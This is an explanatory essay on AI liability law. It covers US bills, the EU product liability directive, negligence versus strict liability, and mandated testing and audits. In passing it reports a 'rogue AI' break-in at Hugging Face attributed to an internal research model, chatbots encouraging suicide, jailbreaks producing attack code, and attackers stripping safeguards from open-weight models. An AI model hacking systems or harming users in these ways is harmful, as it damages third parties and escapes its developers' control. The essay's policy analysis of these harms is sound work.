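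Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would allow similar claims. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (Stone, 2026) lists negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, with the same exception for a "manifestly unreasonable" design. The draft would also impose a separate duty of care on chatbot companies and, after two years, repeal Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from many suits over what their users post.

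The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, is narrower and would not impose strict liability. It covers hacking by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. MeriTalk reports that a developer would be liable if it failed to add reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability.

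Under the bill that Hawley and Murphy announced on 1 October, a developer with reasonable safeguards would escape liability, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. MeriTalk also quotes Hawley as writing that his legislation would cover companies that design agents "in a reckless fashion". Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, instead describes him as pushing for "strict developer liability" at a hearing on 30 September, the day before the announcement. Hawley's slogan that whoever breaks something pays for it also sounds like strict liability. One of the claims in the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley also sponsors, is for strict liability.

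It is unclear whether the bill has been introduced in Congress. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the senators introduced it, while *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the law firm Dickinson Wright, says only that they announced it. Congress had not passed the bill when that article appeared on 9 November.

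In the House, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*; Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A law could do this without imposing strict liability, for example by establishing that developers owe strangers a duty of care while still requiring proof of negligence.

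*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, want developers to bear financial responsibility for unsafe products. But they prefer existing law, which mostly bases liability on negligence, to new rules. The Trump administration's talk of liability therefore does not amount to support for any of these bills. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product law may be too weak to hold developers responsible.

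### The European directive

The European Union already has such a law, the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853). It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and victims will sue under those national laws. The 1985 rules will still govern a model released earlier, unless the developer later changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

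The directive defines software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and treats companies that develop AI systems as manufacturers. A model's developer can also be liable if the model is defective and another firm builds it into a product, just as a brake manufacturer can be liable for defective brakes in a car. As under American product liability law, victims must prove that a defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

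A defect in a model may be very hard for someone outside the company to prove, so the directive eases the victim's burden of proof. Once a victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test results. The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim need only show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm, for the court to presume it. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

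Under the directive, unlike the ARCH Act, a developer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. In 1997 the European Court of Justice interpreted an earlier version of this defence as referring to the most advanced accessible knowledge, not to usual industry practice. Under that interpretation, a developer that skipped a known test could not excuse itself by showing that its rivals had skipped it too.

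The defence weakens the incentive to invent better tests. In the worked example, that incentive came from having to pay for the flaws that existing tests miss. If the defence covers those flaws, the developer gains nothing in court from finding more of them. It might lose the defence for those flaws, since its own research would show that they were discoverable. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and may exclude it for particular kinds of product where the public interest justifies this, so a developer's liability could differ between countries.

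Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and it does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes. The injured patient could therefore sue, but the hospital could not. If a defect in the model had also caused the injury, the stranger's crime would not reduce what the developer owed the patient. The patient would find it hardest to show that people are entitled to expect a model to resist that particular jailbreak.

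| Law or bill | Who pays | Harm covered | Standard | Main defences | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm only | Strict | Model did not cause the harm; contribution too remote | Model bill for states, July 2026 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers | Harm covered by state product law | Product defect, with testing as a factor | No defect; unforeseeable alteration by someone else | Model bill for states, July 2026 |
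| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Physical, psychological, property, financial and reputational | Negligence and warranty claims, plus a strict claim for defective products | No defect; harm came solely from a substantial modification | Introduced September 2025 |
| Blackburn draft | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Much the same as the AI LEAD Act | Negligence, strict liability and warranty claims | No reasonable alternative design, in most design cases | Discussion draft; not introduced by 24 March 2026 |
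| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Hacking damage or loss | Fault | Reasonable safeguards; no reason to know the agent could hack | Announced 1 October 2026; not passed by 9 November |
| EU directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Personal injury, and damage to private property and data | Strict for defective products | Undiscoverable defect; product never put on the market | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

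### Unreleased and open-weight models

Several of these texts would not apply to a testing accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI attributed mainly to an internal research model, according to Dickinson Wright. Under the EU directive, a developer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. The AI LEAD Act's strict liability claim requires a defect at the time of sale or distribution. Its claim for careless design might cover an internal model, although the rules for proving a defective design are also written for products that are sold or distributed. The Future of Life Institute's product bill does not expressly exclude unreleased models, but it relies on state doctrines that normally apply to products the maker has supplied to someone. The Blackburn draft probably has the same limit, since its claims also come from product liability.

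Tsalidis's ARCH Act goes further by declaring the "development, training, and release" of a frontier model abnormally dangerous and making the developer liable for all catastrophic harm the model causes. This most naturally covers a disaster during testing, though a developer might argue that the activity is incomplete until release. The AI Agent Accountability Act could also apply before release because it concerns running an agent, and a company that tests its own agents is their operator as well as their developer.

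If strict liability starts only at release, a developer has a reason to find flaws beforehand but no added reason to contain its experiments well. If liability also covers accidents in testing, the developer has a reason to isolate the model before testing it, but its riskiest tests become more expensive. It might drop some of them, including tests that would have revealed a serious danger.

For open-weight models, the ARCH Act makes the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release, including harm from versions that other people have altered. Suppose a developer publishes a model's parameters in January 2027. If an attacker removes the safeguards and causes a catastrophe in 2031, the developer is liable, provided that such an attack was reasonably foreseeable. If the same thing happens in 2033, the open-weight clause no longer applies,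 but a victim might argue that the developer is still liable under the bill's general rule, which has no five-year limit. The institute's summary treats five years as the limit for open-weight models, so a state that adopted the bill would do well to make that limit explicit.

The product bill has no five-year limit, and it makes safeguard removal something to test for. If a model's parameters may become public, Tsalidis lists trying to remove its safeguards through further training among the tests a court should consider. A developer could avoid liability for an altered model only by proving that the alteration caused the harm and that this kind of alteration was not reasonably foreseeable. The second point would be hard to prove for safeguard removal, because people routinely remove safeguards from open-weight models. The AI LEAD Act would likewise excuse a developer only for harm that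 comes solely from a modification the developer did not authorise or reasonably anticipate.

The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A university that published a model for research would probably qualify. A company that gave away a model to attract customers for its paid services would have a weaker claim. If the directive applied, the right to compensation would normally expire ten years after the company put the model on the market, twice the ARCH Act's period for open weights.

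## The case for negligence rather than strict liability

Many legal scholars want to replace negligence with a stricter rule for AI. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, makes the fullest case for keeping negligence in his 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. He takes the dangers seriously and wants regulation before release as well as lawsuits afterwards, but he thinks courts should still ask whether the developer took reasonable care. A frontier model may do a lot of good for people who never pay the developer, and under negligence, a court can take that good into account.

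He also values the breadth of negligence, which covers careless experiments inside a company, poor protection against theft of a model's parameters, and free releases. Several of the bills would probably not apply to the Hugging Face break-in, but a court could hear it as an ordinary negligence case.

### Benefits the developer cannot charge for

Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its model does to outsiders but receives only part of the value the model creates. In the earlier example, a model had passed its test, release was worth $80 million to the developer, and the remaining expected harm was $104 million. Suppose release would also bring other people $150 million in benefits, for instance by helping to fix flaws in widely used software. Society would then gain $126 million on balance from release, but a strictly liable developer would still withhold the model because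 its expected damages of $104 million would exceed its own $80 million gain.

Negligence gives the better result here partly because the benefits to outsiders happen to exceed the harm. Under that rule, a developer that has tested carefully can ignore both. If the benefits were worth less than $24 million, strict liability would give the better result. If they were still worth $150 million but the remaining expected harm were $300 million, release would leave society $70 million worse off, and the developer would go ahead unless a court could find the release itself negligent. Ramakrishnan compares AI to the internet, and infers from the kind of technology it is that the benefits to outsiders are large.

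Ramakrishnan's examples mostly concern which requests a model fulfills. In one, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet. In another, a model speeds up email so much that a criminal reaches more victims with malicious software. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, but he thinks virtually all courts would refuse to hold it liable. In a third example, a medical chatbot suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. A developer that had to pay for every such death might make the chatbot refuse questions it usually answers well.

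One reply is that a business should close if it cannot pay for the damage it does. Ramakrishnan answers that strict liability would also distort the choices of businesses that stay open. For example, a developer might sell to companies instead of the public because some members of the public are mentally ill and might come to harm.

Shavell has a better reply, which Weil shares. The government can subsidise the benefits and leave strict liability in place. A payment of $150 million on release would solve the problem in the example. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could work out the right amount for a technology with so many uses, and adds that a general subsidy would not change how the developer sets up the model. Suppose that letting the model answer advanced questions about software flaws earns the developer $10 million, is worth $60 million to defenders, and causes $30 million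 of expected harm by helping attackers (these figures are also invented). Society would gain $40 million overall if the model answered, but the strictly liable developer would lose $20 million, so it makes the model refuse and still collects the subsidy for release. Only a subsidy tied to those answers would change its decision, and a legislature is unlikely to write one for each kind of question.

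This argument is weaker where a developer can tell its users apart. OpenAI already gives vetted defenders hacking help from Astra that it denies to the public, and a strictly liable developer could do the same. People who never apply for vetting, perhaps including the staff who run a small hospital's computers, would still go without that help. Vetting also doesn't help once a developer has published a model's parameters.

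Letting developers point to public benefits also carries a risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) warns that developers may claim AI agents are so useful that even large risks look small by comparison, while insisting that they could not have predicted the harm. A jury would struggle to check either claim.

### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities only

A narrower rule could exclude most of these examples. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) argued that courts should treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, partly because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. Courts could apply strict liability only to harm from especially dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leave the programming teacher and the email tool to negligence.

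Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would accept even this, given their reluctance to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things. In a 1985 case against the gun maker Freedom Arms, Oregon's highest court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. A developer sued by the hospital would argue that the stranger's attack was improper use.

For strict liability to apply, the activity must also be uncommon. The American Law Institute's 1977 guidance treated this as one of six factors, but its 2010 guidance rules out strict liability for any activity in common usage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model, and that open-source models from China would do so within a year and a half. If he is right, releasing such a model could become common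 by the end of 2027.

Judges may well refuse to apply strict liability once releasing such models is common, but that would be a poor reason to refuse. The danger to the hospital does not shrink because more companies release them, which supports Shavell's case for no longer restricting strict liability to uncommon activities. Ramakrishnan accepts that a legislature could also set the restriction aside, and the ARCH Act from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would do so.

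Ramakrishnan's other objection, which would apply to a legislature too, is that he sees no natural boundary between abilities that are abnormally dangerous and those that are not. Even if everyone agreed that a model able to carry out a long attack on a power grid by itself is abnormally dangerous, a court would still have to decide whether a model that only finds flaws in sophisticated code is too, or one that only finds them in simple code. These abilities differ in how much harm they are likely to do and how good a reason a developer needs for releasing a model that has them, and a court would weigh the same things in a negligence case.

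The ARCH Act partly avoids this difficulty with its thresholds for computing and harm. Its definition also requires a model capable of catastrophic harm, but a model that has caused a catastrophe meets that requirement. The objection from outside benefits remains. If attackers everywhere already have powerful hacking tools, publishing another one may help defenders more than it helps attackers, but a strictly liable developer would still have to pay for attacks made with it.

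Some AI safety researchers who worry about catastrophe also oppose strict liability. They reject the comparison with dynamite and nuclear power because experts and the public agree that those are dangerous, while experts still disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. They think it unfair to hold a developer liable regardless of its precautions when nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. They argue that stringent legal duties could produce just as much caution, and that courts have handled technical evidence before, including engineering evidence about the safety of a chainsaw. They would make the developer prove that it was not at fault, as some airlines must after an accident. Given the economic and military value of AI, they also put the chances of strict liability becoming law below 15 per cent.

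The fairness argument is the weakest of these. If nobody can guarantee a model's behaviour, someone still has to bear the harm, and the hospital had even less control over the model than the developer did. The consensus argument is better, but it supports waiting for agreement on the risk, and Weil argued for liability as a way to avoid that wait.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, take a middle position. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on how people use the AI and what harm it does. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, suggests choosing by asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would not make AI financial advisers pay for every loss, because the remaining risk comes from the market, which they cannot control, and losses that hit many clients at once are uninsurable.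 Misuse of a frontier model is a harder case. A developer can reduce the risk by testing, but Ramakrishnan expects insurance to be difficult because people can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways.

### When a model's behaviour is evidence of carelessness

Negligence has a practical weakness that its defenders have to address. Proving carelessness takes experts, internal documents and time, and a victim may not sue if this would cost more than they lost. A developer could then cause many small harms and rarely pay for them.

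Ramakrishnan would relieve victims of this burden in the clearest cases, such as when a chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, or assures a psychotic man that his mother is plotting against him and he kills her. Lawsuits against OpenAI have made allegations of both kinds. Normally, a plaintiff must produce enough evidence of carelessness before a judge will let a jury decide the case. Under Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction rule, the model's behaviour would be enough evidence. Courts already reason this way when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the behaviour caused the harm, and the jury could still find that the developer had been careful. In a stronger version of the rule, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

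He suggests several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, whether it violated society's clear expectations of safety, or whether it went against the developer's specific intentions for the model. Because the last definition might lead developers to state their intentions vaguely, he would also count intentions that a developer was careless not to have.

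The choice of test could decide the hospital's case. If the test is the developer's intentions, writing the program for the stranger could count as a malfunction, because the developer meant its model to refuse requests for attack code. Society's expectations are less clear, since people know that jailbreaks exist. The Hugging Face break-in is an easier case because a person who did the same thing would probably have committed a crime.

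Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the malfunction rule comes close to strict liability. He could even accept strict liability limited to clear malfunctions, since he thinks they strongly suggest that the developer either skipped a test that would have found the problem or knew about it and released the model anyway. He still prefers negligence, partly because product liability would not cover models used only inside a company, and partly because a developer that could not pay the full damages has more reason to be careful if having taken care might win it the case.

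But a terrible chatbot conversation is weaker evidence of carelessness than a sponge left inside a patient. Suppose a chatbot encourages suicide once in every 10 million conversations. A test of 100,000 conversations would have about a 1 per cent chance of catching this, yet it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations. A careful developer could miss such a flaw, and a jury that had just read one of those conversations might give little weight to the probabilities. For rare but shocking behaviour, the malfunction rule may therefore work much like strict liability.

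Ramakrishnan also wants to widen the duty of care. Negligence law seldom compensates people for purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer might recover nothing if a carelessly built AI sales agent defrauded her. He would make developers liable for such harm when they carelessly release models that behave like human wrongdoers. This might help the hospital recover its $3 million, if a court accepted that writing the attack program was comparable to a person's crime.

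A possible drawback of a malfunction rule is that plaintiffs who need no other evidence of carelessness have less reason to investigate how a company tested its model. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan expects plaintiffs to keep looking for evidence of careless testing even if they no longer need it to reach a jury, because proof of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

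### Whether a release can itself be careless

Weil's main objection to negligence is that it does not cover the decision to release a model. He develops this objection in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, an unpublished paper from July 2026. Ramakrishnan quotes him as arguing that when a model causes harm that current science cannot predict or prevent, there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, from Tech Policy Press, makes a similar argument using the example of dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when everyone is careful.

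Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be a failure to take care. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all.

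Ramakrishnan accepts that courts rarely ask whether a driver's trip was worth the risk, but he attributes this to social norms. People accept the ordinary dangers of driving, and he sees no such acceptance of a company that releases a model despite a significant risk that it will do serious harm. Juries also hear nothing about economists' distinction between care and activity levels. Under California's standard instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. A developer that argued in its defence that nobody could have made its model safe might even face punitive damages, and he found no AI developer that had tried this defence.

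Ramakrishnan is right that courts can find a release negligent, but his cases do not show that they would do so often. A drug that is too harmful for anyone to use is an extreme case, while a frontier model may be useful to millions of people and dangerous in the hands of a few. The cricket club won *Bolton v. Stone* because the risk was so small. Judges can also rule that a defendant owed no duty of care, and the American Law Institute's guidance mentions this possibility for claims that merely making a product was careless. Ramakrishnan wants judges to use such rulings to protect useful models, but they could also stop a jury from considering whether a company should have released a model at all.

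OpenAI's defence in the Raine case fits Weil's argument quite well. OpenAI argued that it had tested the model and the model had passed, not that the harm was unpreventable. If juries accept such defences, Weil's point holds for any model that passes the customary tests. To find the release in the worked example negligent, a jury would have to notice that a 1.04 per cent chance of a $10 billion loss outweighs an $80 million gain.

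According to Ramakrishnan, Weil also argues that causation is hard to prove when nobody ran the extra tests that might have prevented an injury and nobody fully understands the system. Ramakrishnan thinks courts can judge a developer's care without knowing how its model works internally, but concedes that the causation problem has somewhat more force.

The argument about outside benefits depends on whether courts can judge a developer's decision to release a model, which is disputed. If they can, negligence is the better rule in principle, because a court could approve the release that gains society $126 million and find the developer negligent for the one that costs it $70 million. If courts leave those decisions to developers, a company that tests well can make both releases without paying for the harm.

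### What each rule would ask of a testing team

Suppose a model has passed the test in the worked example. The testing team could spend $20 million on another test, which would find half of any flaws the first one missed.

Under strict liability, the team would have to estimate how much harm this test would prevent. The test would cut expected damages from $104 million to $52 million. After paying for the test and an average of about $500,000 for repairs, the developer would gain about $7 million by releasing the model. Without the test, it would withhold the model. Strict liability can therefore lead a developer to test more and then release a model, an outcome that the argument about outside benefits omits. The team would not have to prove to a court that it had been careful, although its records could still matter if a plaintiff sought punitive damages.

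Under negligence, the team would have to ask which tests a court would expect. Courts give industry practice a lot of weight, as an article in Lawfare also notes, so the team would begin with the tests that other developers run. If nobody else ran the $20 million test and the company expected a jury to follow industry custom, it would skip the test and keep the full $80 million. If the company expected the jury to compare the cost with the $52 million of harm prevented, it would run the test. The team would also record its reasons. If Ramakrishnan is right that courts can judge the release itself, that record should include estimates of the remaining danger and the expected public benefits.

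Under the malfunction rule, one conversation in which the model encouraged a suicide could put the company before a jury. The team would therefore have more reason to look for such behaviour by simulating very large numbers of ordinary conversations, including long ones with distressed users, in addition to hiring experts to attack the safeguards. It would also need to document this search, because that record would be the company's main defence.

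If strict liability applied only to dangerous capabilities, the company would first have to find out whether its model had any. A single test result could make it strictly liable instead of liable only for negligence, so it might be tempted to stop testing before finding a dangerous capability. That would be risky, since tests can seldom prove that a model has none. An attacker with more time or better prompts might find one that the company had missed, and the attack could then be used as evidence in court.

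## The case for requiring tests directly, or for shielding firms that pass them

Negligence and strict liability both let the developer choose its own tests, and make the developer pay only after somebody has been hurt, if at all. A government could instead order tests in advance and block the release if the results were bad. Or it could keep testing voluntary and protect developers from some lawsuits if they pass an outside audit. People who favour ordering tests worry that damages will not deter an overconfident developer, because it never expects to pay them. People who favour protection think juries are badly placed to decide how a developer should test.

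### A limited trial before full release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) make a detailed economic argument for requiring tests in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In their model, a single developer has built an AI system, and nobody knows how much harm it will do. In the first of two periods, the developer offers the system either to everyone or to a limited number of households. A limited trial may reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

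Each household that uses the system gets a benefit worth *v* dollars, net of any harm it expects to suffer from its own use. Each user also does *h* dollars of harm to every household, for example by making fraud more common. If there are *N* households, one more user does *Nh* of harm to the public. The developer suffers *χh* per user, where *χ* is 0 if the harm does not affect it and 1 if it suffers as much as a household.

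The developer can charge users the full *v*. Without regulation, it releases the system to everyone immediately if it expects that:

*χh* ≤ *v*

Society gains from an immediate release only if:

*(N + χ)h* ≤ *v*

Suppose there are a million households, the system is worth $100 to each, and *χ* is 1 (these numbers and the ones for the trial below are invented). Society gains from an immediate release only if each user does less than about $100 of harm in total. The developer counts only its own share of that harm, about a millionth, so it would release the system even if each user did $100 million of harm. The same thresholds apply in the second period, with *v* and *h* updated using the trial's results.

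When the expected harm is above society's threshold, it can still be worth letting some people use the system in order to learn about it. A trial with *m* households is informative with probability (*m*/*κ*)^*α*. Here *κ* is the smallest trial that is certain to be informative, and *α* is between 0 and 1, so each additional user adds less information than the one before. The best size for the trial, up to a maximum of *κ*, is:

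*m* = *κ* × (*αΛN*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

*Λ* compares the value of learning with the cost of exposing one more household:

*Λ* = [*β*/(1 − *β*)] × E[max(*v₂* − (*N* + *χ*)*h₂*, 0)] / [(*N* + *χ*)*h* − *v*]

In this formula, *β* is the weight on the second period, and *v₂* and *h₂* are the estimates after an informative trial. The numerator is the expected gain per household from being able to release the system if the trial goes well. It cannot be negative, because society can withdraw the system if the trial goes badly. The denominator is the net cost of one more user during the trial.

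A developer that wants a trial makes the same calculation, but its *Λ* is higher because it counts only its own share of the harm and has more optimistic beliefs. Suppose *κ* is 100,000, *α* is one half, and *Λ* is 0.1 for society and 0.2 for the developer. Society then wants a trial with 25,000 households, and the developer wants one with 100,000. Society accepts an even chance that its smaller trial will reveal nothing, and it would withdraw the system if that happened.

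The best policy can therefore be to expose fewer people, even where the developer would have run a trial voluntarily. This result applies to trials on the public, which can do harm. A laboratory test like the one in the worked example costs money but, barring accidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, puts no outsiders at risk. Guerreiro and colleagues mention having experts attack a system, but they model only trials with users and leave out the fixed costs of testing. They do not show that developers test too much in the laboratory.

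### Why charging for harm can fail

Suppose a regulator charges the developer for all the harm that households actually suffer. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this charge as a tax and share the revenue among households, but full strict liability would give the developer the same incentive. The developer's expected gain from each user becomes *v* − *χh* − *Nh*, which equals society's net benefit. If the developer and society expect the same harm, the developer chooses the right trial size and makes the right release decision. This extends Shavell's argument about taking care to cover finding out about a danger.

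The result depends on the developer collecting the full value of its system from paying users. Only users benefit in this analysis, so Ramakrishnan's objection about benefits to people who pay nothing does not apply.

If the developer is more optimistic about harm than society is, it expects to pay less than the regulator thinks it will, so it values each extra user too highly. If it expects half as much harm as society does, it will release systems up to twice as harmful as society would accept. If it expects no harm, a charge based on actual harm will not stop it from releasing a system.

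In the worked example, a strictly liable developer that estimated the chance of a flaw at 0.5 per cent instead of 5 per cent would skip the test, because it would expect to spend $50.4 million on the test and repairs to save $40 million in damages.

The developer would have to underestimate the risk almost eightfold to skip the test, however. The correct estimate is 5 per cent, and it would run the test if it put the chance above about 0.63 per cent. A much smaller error could lead to a bad release. If the developer started with an estimate below about 3.9 per cent and the model passed the test, it would go ahead with the release worth $80 million.

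The regulator could charge developers in advance for expected harm, using its own estimate. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this can work, but only if the regulator knows what the developer believes. An optimistic developer expects the trial to bring good news, so the regulator must charge it more to keep its trial small. If the regulator asked developers for their beliefs, they would claim to be pessimists to pay less.

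A limit on what the developer can pay weakens a charge for actual harm even if everyone agrees on the risk. Guerreiro and colleagues set the limit at the developer's sales revenue, so the developer ignores any harm above it. In the worked example, a developer that could pay only $2 billion would expect to pay about $21 million in damages after the model passed its test, although the expected harm was $104 million. It would release the model to gain $80 million. An advance charge with the same limit leads to the right decision in the second period but too large a trial in the first, because once the charge takes all the trial revenue, adding another user costs the developer little or nothing.

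### A required trial followed by approval

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control the number of users directly. If the expected harm is below society's threshold, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it allows only a trial of the size society wants. Developers want more users than the trial permits, so they run it at full size whatever they privately believe. Everyone sees the result, and the regulator then approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

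In the model, this produces the best possible outcome, and the regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs or rely on its ability to pay. A tax can achieve the same outcome if it acts as a ban by taking all the revenue of any developer that departs from the approved number of users.

Approval also works if users overlook harm to themselves, such as from relying too heavily on a chatbot, because the regulator can count this harm when deciding whether to allow the release. The developer can charge such users more than the system is worth to them, which widens the gap between what the developer chooses and what is best for society.

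If nobody can reverse a release, a trial has no value in this analysis, because its results would come too late to act on. The regulator therefore either permits or forbids the release. Publishing an open-weight model is irreversible in this way, although a developer could first run a trial on its own servers and publish the parameters later.

In the worked example, ordering the $50 million test would gain society $346 million even if the developer thought the test was a waste of money. If the test found the flaw, a strictly liable developer would repair it, because the developer could no longer doubt that the flaw existed. Required testing and strict liability could therefore work without an approval stage when the results are this clear. If the model passed, an optimistic developer and a cautious regulator might still disagree about the remaining risk, and only an approval stage would let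 the regulator prevent the release.

### What the regulator would need to know

Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so they rule out by assumption that the developer's lower estimate is the better one. In their model, the regulator also knows how much users value the system and how much a trial of a given size is likely to reveal. Weil favours liability partly because he doubts that governments know enough to choose the right precautions.

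But the worked example suggests that a regulator need not be very reliable to justify ordering a test. If the developer was right that the risk was 0.5 per cent, the test would waste $10.4 million. If the regulator was right that it was 5 per cent, skipping the test would cost society $346 million. Ordering the test would be worthwhile on average if the regulator had more than about a 3 per cent chance of being right. Delay would add to the cost of a mistaken order, perhaps by a lot if a rival was about to release its own model.

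The case for requiring a regulator's approval is weaker than the case for requiring tests, because the regulator could wrongly reject a model that passed. Rejecting the $1 billion model after it passed its test would cost society $896 million, which is the model's value minus the $104 million of expected harm. Only a very pessimistic regulator would make that mistake.

A regulator would also need to judge the tests well, and outside evaluators often depend on the companies they examine. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article republished by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI in its inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. METR spent them on a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. This does not show that METR's findings were biased, but a regulator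 with its own budget and access would be in a stronger position.

Trials with ordinary users may also miss deliberate misuse. If one user in a million is a capable attacker, a trial with 25,000 users has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of including one. A trial limited to vetted customers is even less likely to include one, though it could still reveal common problems, such as bad medical advice. A regulator would learn more about what an attacker could do by requiring that experts try to break the safeguards. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that harm rises in proportion to the number of users, but a single attacker with a biological weapon could do enormous harm.

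The assumption of a single developer also matters. With several developers, a public trial of one model would help rivals judge similar ones, so each company might wait for another to go first. Limiting one company's trial would also do less good if its users could switch to a competitor's untested model. A national regulator could apply the same limits to every domestic company, but not necessarily to those abroad. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that countries need to cooperate when AI does harm across borders.

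Liability for harm works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the risk, and courts can trace the harm and collect the damages. Requiring tests becomes more attractive as these conditions fail. Developers of frontier models probably do know more than regulators, but the two disagree widely about the risk, and it is doubtful that courts could trace the largest harms or collect damages for them. That favours requiring some tests even in a state that also adopts strict liability.

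### Laws that require disclosure or outside audits

Guerreiro and colleagues think Europe is closer to their proposal than the United States is. The EU's AI Act bans some high-risk uses and provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision before full deployment.

American states have relied more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework for managing their models' risks. They must explain how they use national and international standards and industry best practices.

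Illinois lawmakers went further in 2026 by passing SB 315, which requires annual third-party audits. According to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, this is the first requirement of its kind and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Pritzker had not yet signed the bill when the firm described it. Most of the bill would take effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits would not start until 2028. Evaluators are expected to use the delay to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

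Like the California law and New York's RAISE Act, a similar statute on frontier models, SB 315 would not let victims sue for violations. State officials would enforce the audits, so no one would have to trace an injury to a model. But an annual audit is a weaker check than a trial followed by approval. OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with another version within weeks, and at that pace a developer could release several models between audits.

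### Protection for certified developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that lawsuits are a poor way to deal with misuse of frontier models. He notes that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he expects AI to become a similar foundation for other businesses. Courts usually ask whether a harm was foreseeable, but almost any misuse of something as general as intelligence might be foreseeable. Victims would also tend to sue the developer because it had the most money, even if a deployer was more to blame. According to Ball, only about half of what courts award in tort cases reaches the victims, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs.

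The comparison with phone companies is imperfect because a developer can train a model to refuse a request for attack code, while a phone company cannot train its lines to refuse a fraudulent call. Ball also acknowledges that many industries with this protection are heavily regulated. His proposal is meant to provide oversight in return for the protection.

Under Ball's scheme, a government commission licenses private organisations to write safety and security standards for frontier developers. A developer can choose one of these organisations and submit to a yearly audit. If it meets the standards, it receives a certificate that protects it from tort claims over harm caused by people who misuse its models. A developer that opts out stays under the ordinary law.

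A certified developer loses its protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless. It also remains liable for harm caused by its own use of a model, so a certificate would not have protected OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. In the hospital's case, the stranger misused the model, so if the developer had a certificate, the hospital would have to show something worse than ordinary carelessness.

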